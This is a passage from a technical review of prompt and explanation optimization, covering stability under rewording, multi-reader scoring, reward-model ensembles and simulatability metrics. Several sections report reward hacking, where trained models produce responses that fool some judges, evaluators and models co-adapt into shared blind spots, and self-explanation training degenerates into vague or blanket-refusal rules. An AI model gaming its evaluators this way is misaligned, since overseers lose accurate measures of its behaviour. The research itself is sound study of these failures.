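The small batches help to explain why the choice of worst rewrite matters so little. Suppose that a prompt is perfectly stable and that the reader answers correctly 90% of the time in every wording. TARE tests three rewrites on three questions, which produces nine answers. If errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is

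$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

In the other 61% of cases, at least one rewrite leads to an error, and TARE treats the rewrite with the most errors as the prompt's weakest wording, even though all the wordings are equally good.

This also makes comparisons between prompts unreliable. Suppose a revised prompt produces correct answers 95% of the time in every wording, compared with 90% for the current one. By the same calculation, the revised prompt's worst rewrite makes fewer errors than the current prompt's worst rewrite in only 41% of comparisons. They tie in 43%, and the revised prompt's worst rewrite makes more errors in 15%. In practice, the percentages will differ because errors aren't independent: all three rewrites can fail on the same hard question. The validation check is much more precise, but it tests only one rewrite of each prompt.

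Wan and colleagues conclude that their optimizers reduce textual sharpness, but they don't report the sharpness of the final prompts. Their tables, including those in the appendix, give ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under new rewrites. The gains are evidence that TARE finds better prompts for these reader models, but not that those prompts withstand rewording better than TextGrad's.

### Why one study finds a cost and the other a gain

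The scoring rules partly explain the difference. The clinical optimizer can accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer flips, while TARE doesn't reward a prompt for scoring the same 53% in every wording.

The clinical researchers ran one optimizer with and without the stability term, which isolates that term's effect fairly well. Wan and colleagues compared TARE with a different optimizer that made far fewer calls and used different instructions for revising prompts, so their gain combines the effects of all these changes.

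The choice of test questions also matters. The clinical study measured accuracy on the same records it used for selection, which favors accuracy-only scoring. TARE was tested on new questions, where prompts that scored well in training by chance lose their advantage. But the test kept the original wording, so any benefit from a lucky phrase would have remained. Based on the earlier example with 20 candidates, scoring over rewrites should lower the gain in that wording. TARE's higher accuracy therefore probably comes from better revisions or more testing, not from discounting lucky phrases.

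The effect on accuracy may depend mostly on how a prompt becomes stable. As in the earlier counting example, an added instruction can make a prompt both more accurate and more stable. A prompt that pushes the reader toward one label is also stable, but it discards information. The technical terms and directions that Xie and colleagues added seem to have had both effects, helping with code but restricting creative writing. Maverick may have become more stable by answering almost every question the same way.

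### How much instability is left in newer readers?

TARE's reader models date from 2024. The clinical readers are newer, but stronger models have since replaced them. The 2026 studies of newer readers don't run these optimizers, but they show how much an optimizer could gain.

On some tasks, there is almost no stability to gain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the US law school admission test, compared results with no added prompt, an expert role and a restricted answer format. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Such high scores leave little room for any prompt to help, and the three versions differed in content as well as wording.

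Results also varied little in *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models bring a user's stored memories into conversations where they don't belong. After paraphrasing, the failure rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 50 samples, these are net changes of one to four cases.

GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on paraphrased questions, perhaps partly because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. In the same tests, none of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2 points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of TARE's readers, lost nothing. These tests reworded the questions, not the instructions, so they are only indirect evidence of what TARE could gain.

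Open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how far a model's inventions depart from familiar forms, compared its usual prompt with five handwritten paraphrases. Across the six wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus outscored Astra on four wordings and trailed it on two. Each paraphrase's average comes from only ten responses, and the paraphrases may not ask for exactly the same thing, but the ranges are large compared with the scores.

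A stability term probably helps little when the reader model already answers consistently. Haiku's answers on sclerosis types changed only 7.3% of the time after accuracy-only scoring, and joint scoring didn't reduce that rate further. Optimizers are more likely to improve stability usefully on open-ended tasks, but a flip rate can only be measured when answers either match or differ. For stories and other free text, an optimizer would have to compare quality scores instead.

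## Does scoring with several reader models do the same job?

Scoring with several reader models does a related but different job. It reduces effects specific to one reader, but a phrase that suits most models keeps its advantage, as explained earlier.

The earlier example with 20 candidates gives a rough comparison. Suppose reader-specific effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as wording effects, and content effects still have a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring noise and interactions, content then accounts for about 1.6 points of the winner's expected gain when the optimizer uses one wording and one reader. This rises to 1.9 with either four wordings and one reader or one wording and four readers. Two wordings with two readers also make four combinations, but they raise it to 2.1 because averaging shrinks both the wording and reader effects. An optimizer that can score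 only a few combinations should vary both, unless one effect is much larger than the other.

In one possible design, the optimizer would find the segments of a prompt that most influence the result, and a generator model would propose edits to them. Several small judge models would then try each edited prompt, and their combined losses would determine which edit to keep. These judges would replace the single reader model in an ordinary optimizer.

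In the shop's case, the generator might propose adding the warranty rule or asking for the label at the end. Suppose that three judges each have a loss of 0.3 with the warranty rule, and losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 with the label request. The label request has the lower loss with the first judge alone, but the warranty rule has the lower average loss across all three, 0.30 compared with 0.37.

Small judges take little compute to run, but they may share weaknesses that a larger model lacks, such as trouble with output formats. If a prompt scores higher because it corrects a shared weakness, averaging over three small judges wouldn't remove that gain, and it could disappear when a larger model uses the prompt.

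### The average reader or the worst one

An optimizer can average the scores from several readers or use the lowest, as with rewrites. But readers differ in ability, so their scores often vary much more than the scores for rewrites of one prompt. The lowest score then usually comes from the weakest reader, whatever the prompt, and an optimizer that uses it ends up tuning the prompt for that reader alone.

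Comparing each reader with its own starting score avoids this. The optimizer then ranks prompts by the smallest gain that any reader makes over the seed:

$$\min_m \big[\hat S_m(p) - \hat S_m(p_{\text{seed}})\big]$$

With the invented scores below, each rule chooses a different prompt.

| Prompt | Reader X | Reader Y | Reader Z | Mean | Lowest score | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
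| Seed | 90 | 85 | 55 | 76.7 | 55 | 0 |
| D | 93 | 88 | 66 | 82.3 | 66 | **3** |
| E | 84 | 80 | 68 | 77.3 | **68** | −6 |
| F | 97 | 94 | 57 | **82.7** | 57 | 2 |

Prompt E wins when prompts are ranked by their lowest score, even though the two stronger readers do worse with it. A reader that is too weak for the task is a bigger problem, because it scores close to zero with every prompt, so the lowest score no longer ranks them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses a similar problem in reinforcement learning. If the reward could take any form, every policy that entered a situation missing from the data would look equally bad in the worst case, so the paper's main measure excludes those situations.

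If prompts are scored by their smallest gain across readers, a reader that already scores 99% would hide large differences in how much the prompts help the other readers, because it can't gain more than one point. A sensible compromise is to reject prompts that clearly harm any reader and choose among the rest by mean gain.

Whether to use the worst score or the mean also depends on why the optimizer has several readers. If customers will use the prompt with all of them, the worst score matters because some customers will get that result. If the readers only stand in for a model that nobody can test yet, the mean is the better estimate of how that model will do.

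### One prompt for all readers or one for each

A prompt that works well for every reader may not be the best one for any of them. The average loss from using a single prompt is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_p \hat S_m(p) \;-\; \max_p \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat S_m(p)$$

The first term uses the best prompt for each reader, and the second uses the one prompt with the highest mean score across readers. The loss can't be negative on any fixed set of scores.

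The shape-naming results from Shi and colleagues, described earlier, make a good example because the two readers needed different help.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 65.5 | 43 | 54.3 |
| Seed with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Seed with solved examples | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| Best of these for each reader | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The best shared prompt uses solved examples and averages 66%, nine points less than when each reader gets its own best prompt. The whole loss comes from DeepSeek-V3, which scores slightly lower than it does with the seed prompt. Ranking prompts by their smallest gain across readers would be even more cautious. Each of the two additions lowers one reader's score by at least three points, so the optimizer would keep the seed prompt and give up almost 12 points of average accuracy.

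A loss like this happens only when instructions conflict. The shop's candidate C doesn't hurt Reader Y, so one prompt could contain both the warranty rule and the request to put the label last without hurting either reader. Steps and solved examples might also work together on the shape task.

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) produce a separate version of the prompt for each model. Their Amazon system extracts product details, such as color or screen size, from shop listings. It divides a prompt into its meaning (the definitions and labeling rules), its output structure, and the conventions of a particular model, such as how to mark sections. The optimizer keeps the definitions and labeling rules word for word and searches for better versions of the other two parts.

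The optimizer rejects any version that breaks the required output format or a policy rule. It ranks the others by

$$U = J - \lambda \cdot \text{Risk}$$

where $J$ measures extraction quality and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The risk term covers format and policy violations, and also instability, meaning that the output changes when the same prompt runs again with random sampling. This differs from the clinical optimizer's flip rate, which compares different wordings. A prompt can give the same output on every run and still fail when someone rewords it. Removing the whole risk term led to more invalid and unsafe outputs, but this doesn't show how much the instability part contributes.

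Venkataraman and colleagues also tested the original prompt, unchanged, on each model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) and recall (the share of true values that the model finds).

| Model | Reused prompt | Translated prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | 1.45 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | 1.44 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | 0.47 |
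| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | 0.56 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92 | 77.49 | 0.57 |

Translation added 0.9 points on average, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.2. Recall rose for all five models, while precision fell for four of them, so the translated prompts mostly made the models fill in more values. The paper also reports gains of up to 2.9 points, but in those runs the model could also see product images, so the gains don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

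These figures measure the loss from reusing a prompt written for another model, not from optimizing one prompt for all the models. A successful joint search should do at least as well as the reused prompt, so its average loss against these translations should be no more than 0.9 points. The loss against fully separate prompts could be larger, because the framework never adapts the definitions and rules to each model. For comparison, Wang, Liu and colleagues tuned whole prompts for code and found a loss of 10.8 points for Llama.

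Separate prompts can also cost more to run. With the Claude models, a call with the translated prompt cost 16.2 cents instead of 5.1, for a gain of less than 0.6 points. Someone also has to check and maintain every version, although automation cut the work of adapting a prompt from about 60 person-days per model to two.

### When readers share the same errors

Averaging over readers works best when their errors are unrelated. Researchers have studied this problem for longer with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. Developers train the language model to get high scores, or have it write many responses and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, the resulting responses may score well because of the reward model's errors, much as an optimized prompt may score well because of a reader's quirks.

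In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, both to supply the preferences that the five learned from and to measure the true quality of the selected responses. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of those preferences to imitate human disagreement.

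The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. Without the reversed preferences, all three prevented overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the measured score keeps rising, when the researchers kept the best of up to 12,500 responses. With the reversed preferences, the lowest score and the mean with a variance penalty still prevented it, but the plain mean did not.

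The mean failed because one badly mistaken member of the ensemble can raise it. Similarly, a trick that adds 20 points on one reader model and nothing on four others raises the mean by four. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same process in training, where a model that maximizes the mean quickly learns to produce responses that fool only some members. Using the lowest score instead of the mean keeps such responses from scoring well, as long as at least one member isn't fooled.

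Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether the members of an ensemble make different errors. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then turned each one into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

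Reward models built on the same starting model shared more errors, and ensembles of them gave less protection than ensembles with different starting models. For a prompt optimizer, this suggests that several fine-tuned versions of one model make a poor set of reader models, even if their test scores look independent. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ways to reduce an ensemble's computation, including putting several scoring heads on one shared network, but this evidence suggests that the networks should differ.

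Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these errors, so no way of combining the scores could have removed them.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score worked worse than using the mean or median, which Coste and colleagues' results would not suggest. The random label errors in the earlier study may have favored the lowest score, because such errors make members fail in different ways. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, where members are more likely to fail together. They also had to adjust the training so that all members scored on the same scale, because otherwise the lowest score would have been meaningless. Comparing readers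 by their gains over the seed solves a similar problem.

More recent work measures how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express it as the number of independent judges that would reduce error by the same amount:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

$J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. In the example with 20 candidates, four readers with equally correlated errors would raise the winner's expected content from 1.6 points to 1.7, compared with 1.9 if their errors were independent.

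The real overlap may be smaller, because Afrin and Shihab measured these errors against another learned judge, and they prove that this judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Reader models may also have less in common than reward models do, since the models Chlenski and colleagues tested responded quite differently to the same change of prompt.

Afrin and Shihab then tested whether ensembles choose better answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems and got at least one right on 44 of them. Choosing by the score of the single judge that had done best on separate problems gave a correct answer for 9 problems. Choosing by the mean of five judges' scores gave 12, and choosing by the lowest of the five gave 13. None of the six rules tested was clearly better or worse than the mean. Using five judges instead of one improved the choice by 2.8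 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The ensemble helped more by correcting exaggerated scores than by finding better answers. Similarly, adding readers to a prompt optimizer may make its measured gains more realistic without producing much better prompts. The evidence comes from one task and one weak model, so the size of the improvement could be quite different with other tasks or models.

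Agreement among judges can't reveal an error they all make. If five judges give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that you can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Updating the evaluators doesn't necessarily help either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how evaluators and the models trained with them can adapt to each other until both have the same blind spots.

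A reliable answer key shows an optimizer whether answers are correct, but not why a prompt helps. If a prompt raises the scores of five reader models equally, the cause could be good content or a phrase that happens to work on all five. Testing paraphrases of the prompt can sometimes show which, and so can testing it on a reader model that had very different training and wasn't used in the search.

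### Merging feedback from several readers

Using several reader models can also affect how an optimizer writes new candidates. Many optimizers show the writing model a reader's mistakes and ask for a revision. With five readers, the optimizer can request a separate critique of each reader's mistakes or one critique of them all.

Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, studied a similar choice with several criteria instead of several readers. They used TextGrad to optimize prompts for a model that rates summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In TextGrad, one model criticizes the ratings, another turns the criticisms into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the prompt. Darshan and Divekar varied which of these steps handled the criteria separately and which handled all four at once.

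Suggested edits were much less specific when one call had to cover all four criteria. Another language model scored them 3.7 out of 10 on average for how closely they addressed a single criterion, compared with 9.0 when each call covered one. In six of ten configurations with Qwen3 models, optimization never improved on the initial prompt ("Rate from 1 to 5"). All six dealt with several criteria, while both configurations that optimized a separate prompt for each criterion improved.

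Vague suggestions can't be the only cause, because in two of the six failures every criterion was handled separately at all three steps before the instructions were put into one prompt. To test this last step, Darshan and Divekar combined the best separately tuned instructions for the four criteria. The combined prompt's correlation with human ratings was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for separate prompts and 0.284 for the initial prompt. Length may be part of the reason, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four. An optimizer that added a paragraph for each reader's weakness could create the same imbalance.

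Stronger models mostly avoided this stagnation. With DeepSeek v4, all five configurations improved, although merged suggestions were again only about half as specific. Separate prompts gained the most, rising from 0.287 to 0.403, but the configurations that used one prompt for all criteria started at about 0.38 and finished higher, between 0.409 and 0.429.

Suggesting edits for each criterion separately and then making one combined revision scored highest, at 0.429. Merging the suggestions first scored 0.418, a small difference for three runs. A prompt optimizer could treat readers the same way, writing a separate critique for each and then making a single revision based on all of them. It could still choose among the revised prompts by their mean score, since averaging the scores doesn't make the written feedback less specific.

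## What happens when the optimized text is an explanation?

Optimizers can score both prompts and explanations. A natural score for an explanation of a model's behavior is simulatability, which measures how much the explanation improves a reader's predictions of that behavior.

### Simulatability

A simulator is the reader model that makes these predictions. In symbols, simulatability is the change in its accuracy:

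$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose the shop wants to know how its model will label new messages. A customer reports that a kettle broke within its warranty period and demands money back, and the model answers "repair". The simulator receives this exchange and a changed message in which the warranty has expired. Without an explanation, it predicts "repair" again. With the explanation "The model chooses repair only while the warranty lasts", it correctly predicts "refund". If the simulator gets 12 of 20 such predictions right without the explanation and 17 with it, its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, so simulatability is 25 percentage points.

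Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, divide this gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

In the example, the normalized gain is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, so the explanation removed 62.5% of the simulator's errors. Normalized gain compares simulators with different starting scores more fairly when explanations help, but it magnifies losses for those that start with high scores. A fall from 90% to 85% counts as −0.5, compared with −0.125 for a fall from 60% to 55%.

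### Training a model to describe itself

Self-CTRL uses a score of this kind as a training reward. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B responds to two prompts. One asks for a short rule describing what the model will and won't write, and under which conditions, for a category of requests such as those that encourage discrimination. The other is a concrete request from that category. The model doesn't see its rule when it answers the request, or its answer when it writes the rule.

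A consistency function $\phi$ scores how well the rule and the answer fit together. To improve the rules, the training program samples several rules $e^{(i)}$ and compares each with the model's most likely answer $y^{\text{ref}}$:

$$r^{(i)} = \phi\big(e^{(i)},\, y^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Reinforcement learning then makes rules with a high reward $r^{(i)}$ more likely. The same method can change the answers to fit the rules, or change both at once. Unlike a prompt optimizer, it alters the model's weights.

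In a simpler experiment, the model imitates flips of biased coins and states each coin's chance of heads. Here $\phi$ is a formula that measures how probable the model's own flips are given the stated chance. Optimization can't exploit phrasing or a reader model's quirks, because the explanation is a number and a formula scores it. For coins whose bias the researchers had never told the model, the $R^2$ between its stated biases and its actual flips rose from −0.23, worse than stating the average bias for every coin, to 0.65.

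Rules in ordinary language need a judge, so Pres and colleagues used a jury of language-model judges that follow different ethical theories, with the jury's mean score as the reward. Jurors should disagree more about a vague rule, such as a promise to be respectful, than about a precise one. The jurors appear to be one model with different instructions, so averaging their scores is closer to averaging over wordings of a judge's prompt than to averaging over readers.

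Simple versions of this training often ended with the model reporting that it follows the principle "be safe" in every situation, which may be true but doesn't help anyone predict a refusal. A model could also be perfectly consistent with its stated rule by refusing everything and saying so, much like the clinical prompt that gives every patient the same label. When training the answers, Pres and colleagues therefore penalized refusals that the stated rule doesn't require. The requests also have to fall on both sides of a rule, with some refused and others answered. Qwen3-8B complied so readily that it produced too few refusals for a precise rule to score better than a vague one.

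The evaluation used a different reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Training the rules raised the normalized gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini also used the rules to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of the requests written with the untrained rules and 92% of those written with the trained rules. Because Gemini wasn't the training judge, these gains are good evidence that the optimized rules contain useful content. The evidence would be stronger if the gains also held with other new readers and with reworded rules.

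Training the answers instead of the rules raised the jury's consistency score, but Gemini's normalized gain was −0.29, which means the rules made its predictions worse. For a related test, Pres and colleagues suggest that untrained rules stay vague and that models differ in how they interpret them. A higher score from the training judge therefore doesn't guarantee that another reader can use the explanation.

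### When weak and strong simulators disagree

*Would this change your answer?* tested explanations on five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers first looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to neutral letters reduced the errors to one in 30.

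For each such experiment, the simulator judges a claim, for example that renaming the parameters would change the model's answer. It judges the claim first with the conversation alone, then with the model's explanation of its own behavior added. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15.

Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned to write these explanations by imitating reports of the experiments. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help the simulators. After training, both models' explanations helped the weakest simulators and hurt the strongest. The trained models confidently named specific edits that would change their behavior, but were often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation, so a plausible mistake could only mislead them.

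The training didn't use simulator scores, so optimizing for a weak reader didn't cause the split. But an optimizer with one weak simulator would have favored these explanations, and one that averages over several simulators might have too. The table compares a bold explanation, which names specific edits, with a cautious one. Its numbers are invented because the study plots the results without printing each simulator's accuracy.

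| Simulator | No explanation | Bold explanation | Gain | Cautious explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 55 | 67 | 12 | 57 | 2 |
| Second | 60 | 68 | 8 | 62 | 2 |
| Third | 68 | 70 | 2 | 70 | 2 |
| Fourth | 76 | 72 | −4 | 77 | 1 |
| Strongest | 80 | 74 | −6 | 81 | 1 |
| Mean | 67.8 | 70.2 | 2.4 | 69.4 | 1.6 |

Ranking by the mean favors the bold explanation, even though that explanation misleads the two strongest simulators. Ranking by the smallest gain favors the cautious one, and an optimizer that requires every simulator to gain would reject the bold one. As with prompts, the rule has to compare gains, because ranking by the lowest accuracy would favor the bold explanation, 67% to 57%.

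The smallest gain is also a noisy measure. Suppose an explanation has no real effect on the accuracy of five simulators but changes 20% of their predictions on 200 claims. Each measured gain then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and if the errors are independent, the smallest of the five will average −3.7 points. Even an explanation with a real gain of two points for every simulator would usually fail a rule that rejects any explanation with a measured loss. With 1,500 claims, roughly as many as the researchers had for Qwen3-8B, the smallest gain for an explanation with no effect would average −1.3 points.

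Some explanations contain too little information for any optimizer to improve them. *Would this change your answer?* also gave Opus 4.8 access to three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of them improved its predictions, and the results were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain. The tools' descriptions usually covered the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit really changed the behavior.

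### Good predictions without the explanation

A simulator can also score well by doing the original task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that small text classifiers give to biographies, film reviews and other texts. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a simulator that always chose the text's true label would score 50%.

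On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only a task description and the class names. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any explanation or example of its behavior. Adding explanations changed few predictions. For a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.

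Explanations helped most on texts with labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't just solve the task itself. Three of the four simulators made small gains from explanations overall, but Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. This is one reason Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results. All four had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger simulators may use explanations better.

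Replacing the class names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each number stands for. Poché and colleagues built a baseline that does only this, for example by giving "surgeon" as the whole explanation for one numbered class. It scored higher than every real explanation method they tested, so they recommend including such a baseline whenever class names are hidden.

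Leaked labels are the more serious problem for an optimizer. If simulators ignore the explanations, the candidates all get similar scores and the winner is largely a matter of luck. A leaked label gives one candidate an advantage with every simulator that understands it. Rewording the explanation doesn't help much, because a synonym for "surgeon" reveals the same label.

A model's reasoning can also help a simulator by making the task easier. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5 mini predicted how other models would answer questions about a passage. Llama's step-by-step reasoning on one question raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in predicting Llama's answer to another question by 24.0 points, and in predicting the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about how Llama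 behaves.

Tests of explanations for a model's internal features can contain shortcuts unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored test runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In each test, a language model sees a short text and decides whether the marked words fit the feature's description. The program that builds the examples centers each positive one on the point where the feature is most active, so the middle word is nearly always marked in positive examples and almost never in negative ones.

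A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged equally over positive and negative examples. The language models scored 83.8%. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in negative examples were instead random, the rule would score 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models. Another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 96.9%.

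The language models may not have used this shortcut. They rarely followed the middle word when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such examples for each model. But a scorer trained on such data could learn the shortcut. When Chen trained a small scorer without any descriptions, it reached 83% of the score that the same kind of scorer reached with them.

A scorer that relied on this shortcut would give every explanation the same high score, so the optimizer couldn't choose between them. A simple check is to swap explanations between features, which should make the score drop sharply if the scorer is using the explanations. In texts cut at random points, the predictions of Jev, the model that also appeared in the chess study, had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity. With swapped explanations, the correlation was 0.013.

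### Do simulators predict what helps people?

Researchers often use simulators because studies with people are expensive. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both simulators and people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

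Language-model judges gained far more from explanations, about 31 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Part of that gain may come from the judges guessing more often, since they could also abstain for lack of information. As in *Would this change your answer?*, explanations helped the weaker reader more, although here the stronger one also benefited on average.

On the questions people answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. An optimizer that uses these judges could therefore choose explanations that do little to help people.

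The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped some of them predict correctly when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. Anyone optimizing explanations for human readers should measure accuracy and confidence separately, because an explanation that makes people surer of wrong predictions is worse than no explanation.

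### Rewording explanations

Fluent writing doesn't necessarily make an explanation more useful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares two ways of presenting evidence about which parts of a passage most influenced a model's answer. In the first, a fixed template quotes the most influential sentence. In the second, GPT-4o mini rewrites the evidence as one fluent sentence and is told to add nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 1,204 questions.

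| Model explained | Template | Fluent version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 2.4 |

If the two versions contain the same information, the average difference of nearly 12 points comes from wording. But a short summary can easily omit details that a full quotation keeps and that a simulator may need for a different question. The study also attributes simulatability more to information than to fluency. An optimizer that averaged the two versions would give the Llama explanation 9.3 points, lowering its score because of details GPT-4o mini may have left out.

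Rewording can also test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used four tests that alter the reasoning. In the paraphrase test, a program rewords the first part, the model writes the rest again, and the answer should stay the same. In the mistake test, the program adds an error, and the answer should change. The other two tests cut the reasoning short or replace it with meaningless symbols.

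For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning and trained the model to prefer the one that scored best on one test. This improved scores on another test in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Gains didn't transfer consistently between the paraphrase and mistake tests, for example.

The paraphrase test and the mistake test can conflict. A model whose answer doesn't depend on its reasoning will keep that answer when the reasoning is paraphrased, which passes the first test, but also when a serious mistake is added, which fails the second. A model whose answer changes after every edit has the opposite problem. An optimizer should therefore look for explanations that lead to the same predictions when reworded and different predictions when their meaning changes.

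Training on a measure that depends less on the text gave more consistent results. The measure is whether the model's answer changes after the knowledge behind a reasoning step is removed from its weights. Optimizing for it improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons.

### Rewrites inside the optimization loop

Self-CTRL scores each rule in a single wording, and *Would this change your answer?* does the same with its trained explanations. When Sun and colleagues train on the paraphrase test, a reworded version influences which reasoning the model learns to prefer. But their score measures whether the model's own answer stays the same, not whether a simulator can predict it. The model also rewrites the rest of its reasoning, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

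The nearest method to TARE's search for harmful rewrites is ATARE's procedure for correcting worked solutions, described earlier. In symbols, the $K$ versions of an incorrect solution $s$ are

$$C(s) = \big\{\, s_{\text{correct}} \oplus g_i(s_{\text{flaw}}) \,\big\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

where $g_i$ writes the error in a new form and $\oplus$ joins it to the unchanged correct steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that a solution correctly finds that a ball takes two seconds to fall 20 meters, then divides 20 by two and gives 10 meters per second as its final speed. That is the average speed, and the final speed is twice as high. ATARE would keep the calculation of the time and produce several arguments that confuse average with final speed.

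Wan and colleagues leave the correct steps unchanged because even a small change to an early step can invalidate everything that follows. This protects the logic, but the optimizer never tests whether a reader could follow those steps if they were worded differently. ATARE is also meant to make the solution correct, not to help a simulator or a student predict anything.

An optimizer for explanations could instead average each simulator's gain across several wordings of a candidate explanation and rank candidates by their smallest average. With four wordings, five simulators and 200 claims, each candidate would take 4,000 simulator calls, or 1,000 if the optimizer divided the claims among the wordings. The predictions without an explanation would take another 1,000 calls, made once for the whole search.

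## Which quirks survive rewriting, and when does rewriting damage content?

Scoring over rewrites removes a quirk only if the rewrites change whatever produced the gain. For a good prompt to be scored fairly, the rewrites must also keep its meaning. In practice, some quirks survive a faithful paraphrase, and paraphrasing sometimes breaks useful instructions.

### Exploits written as instructions

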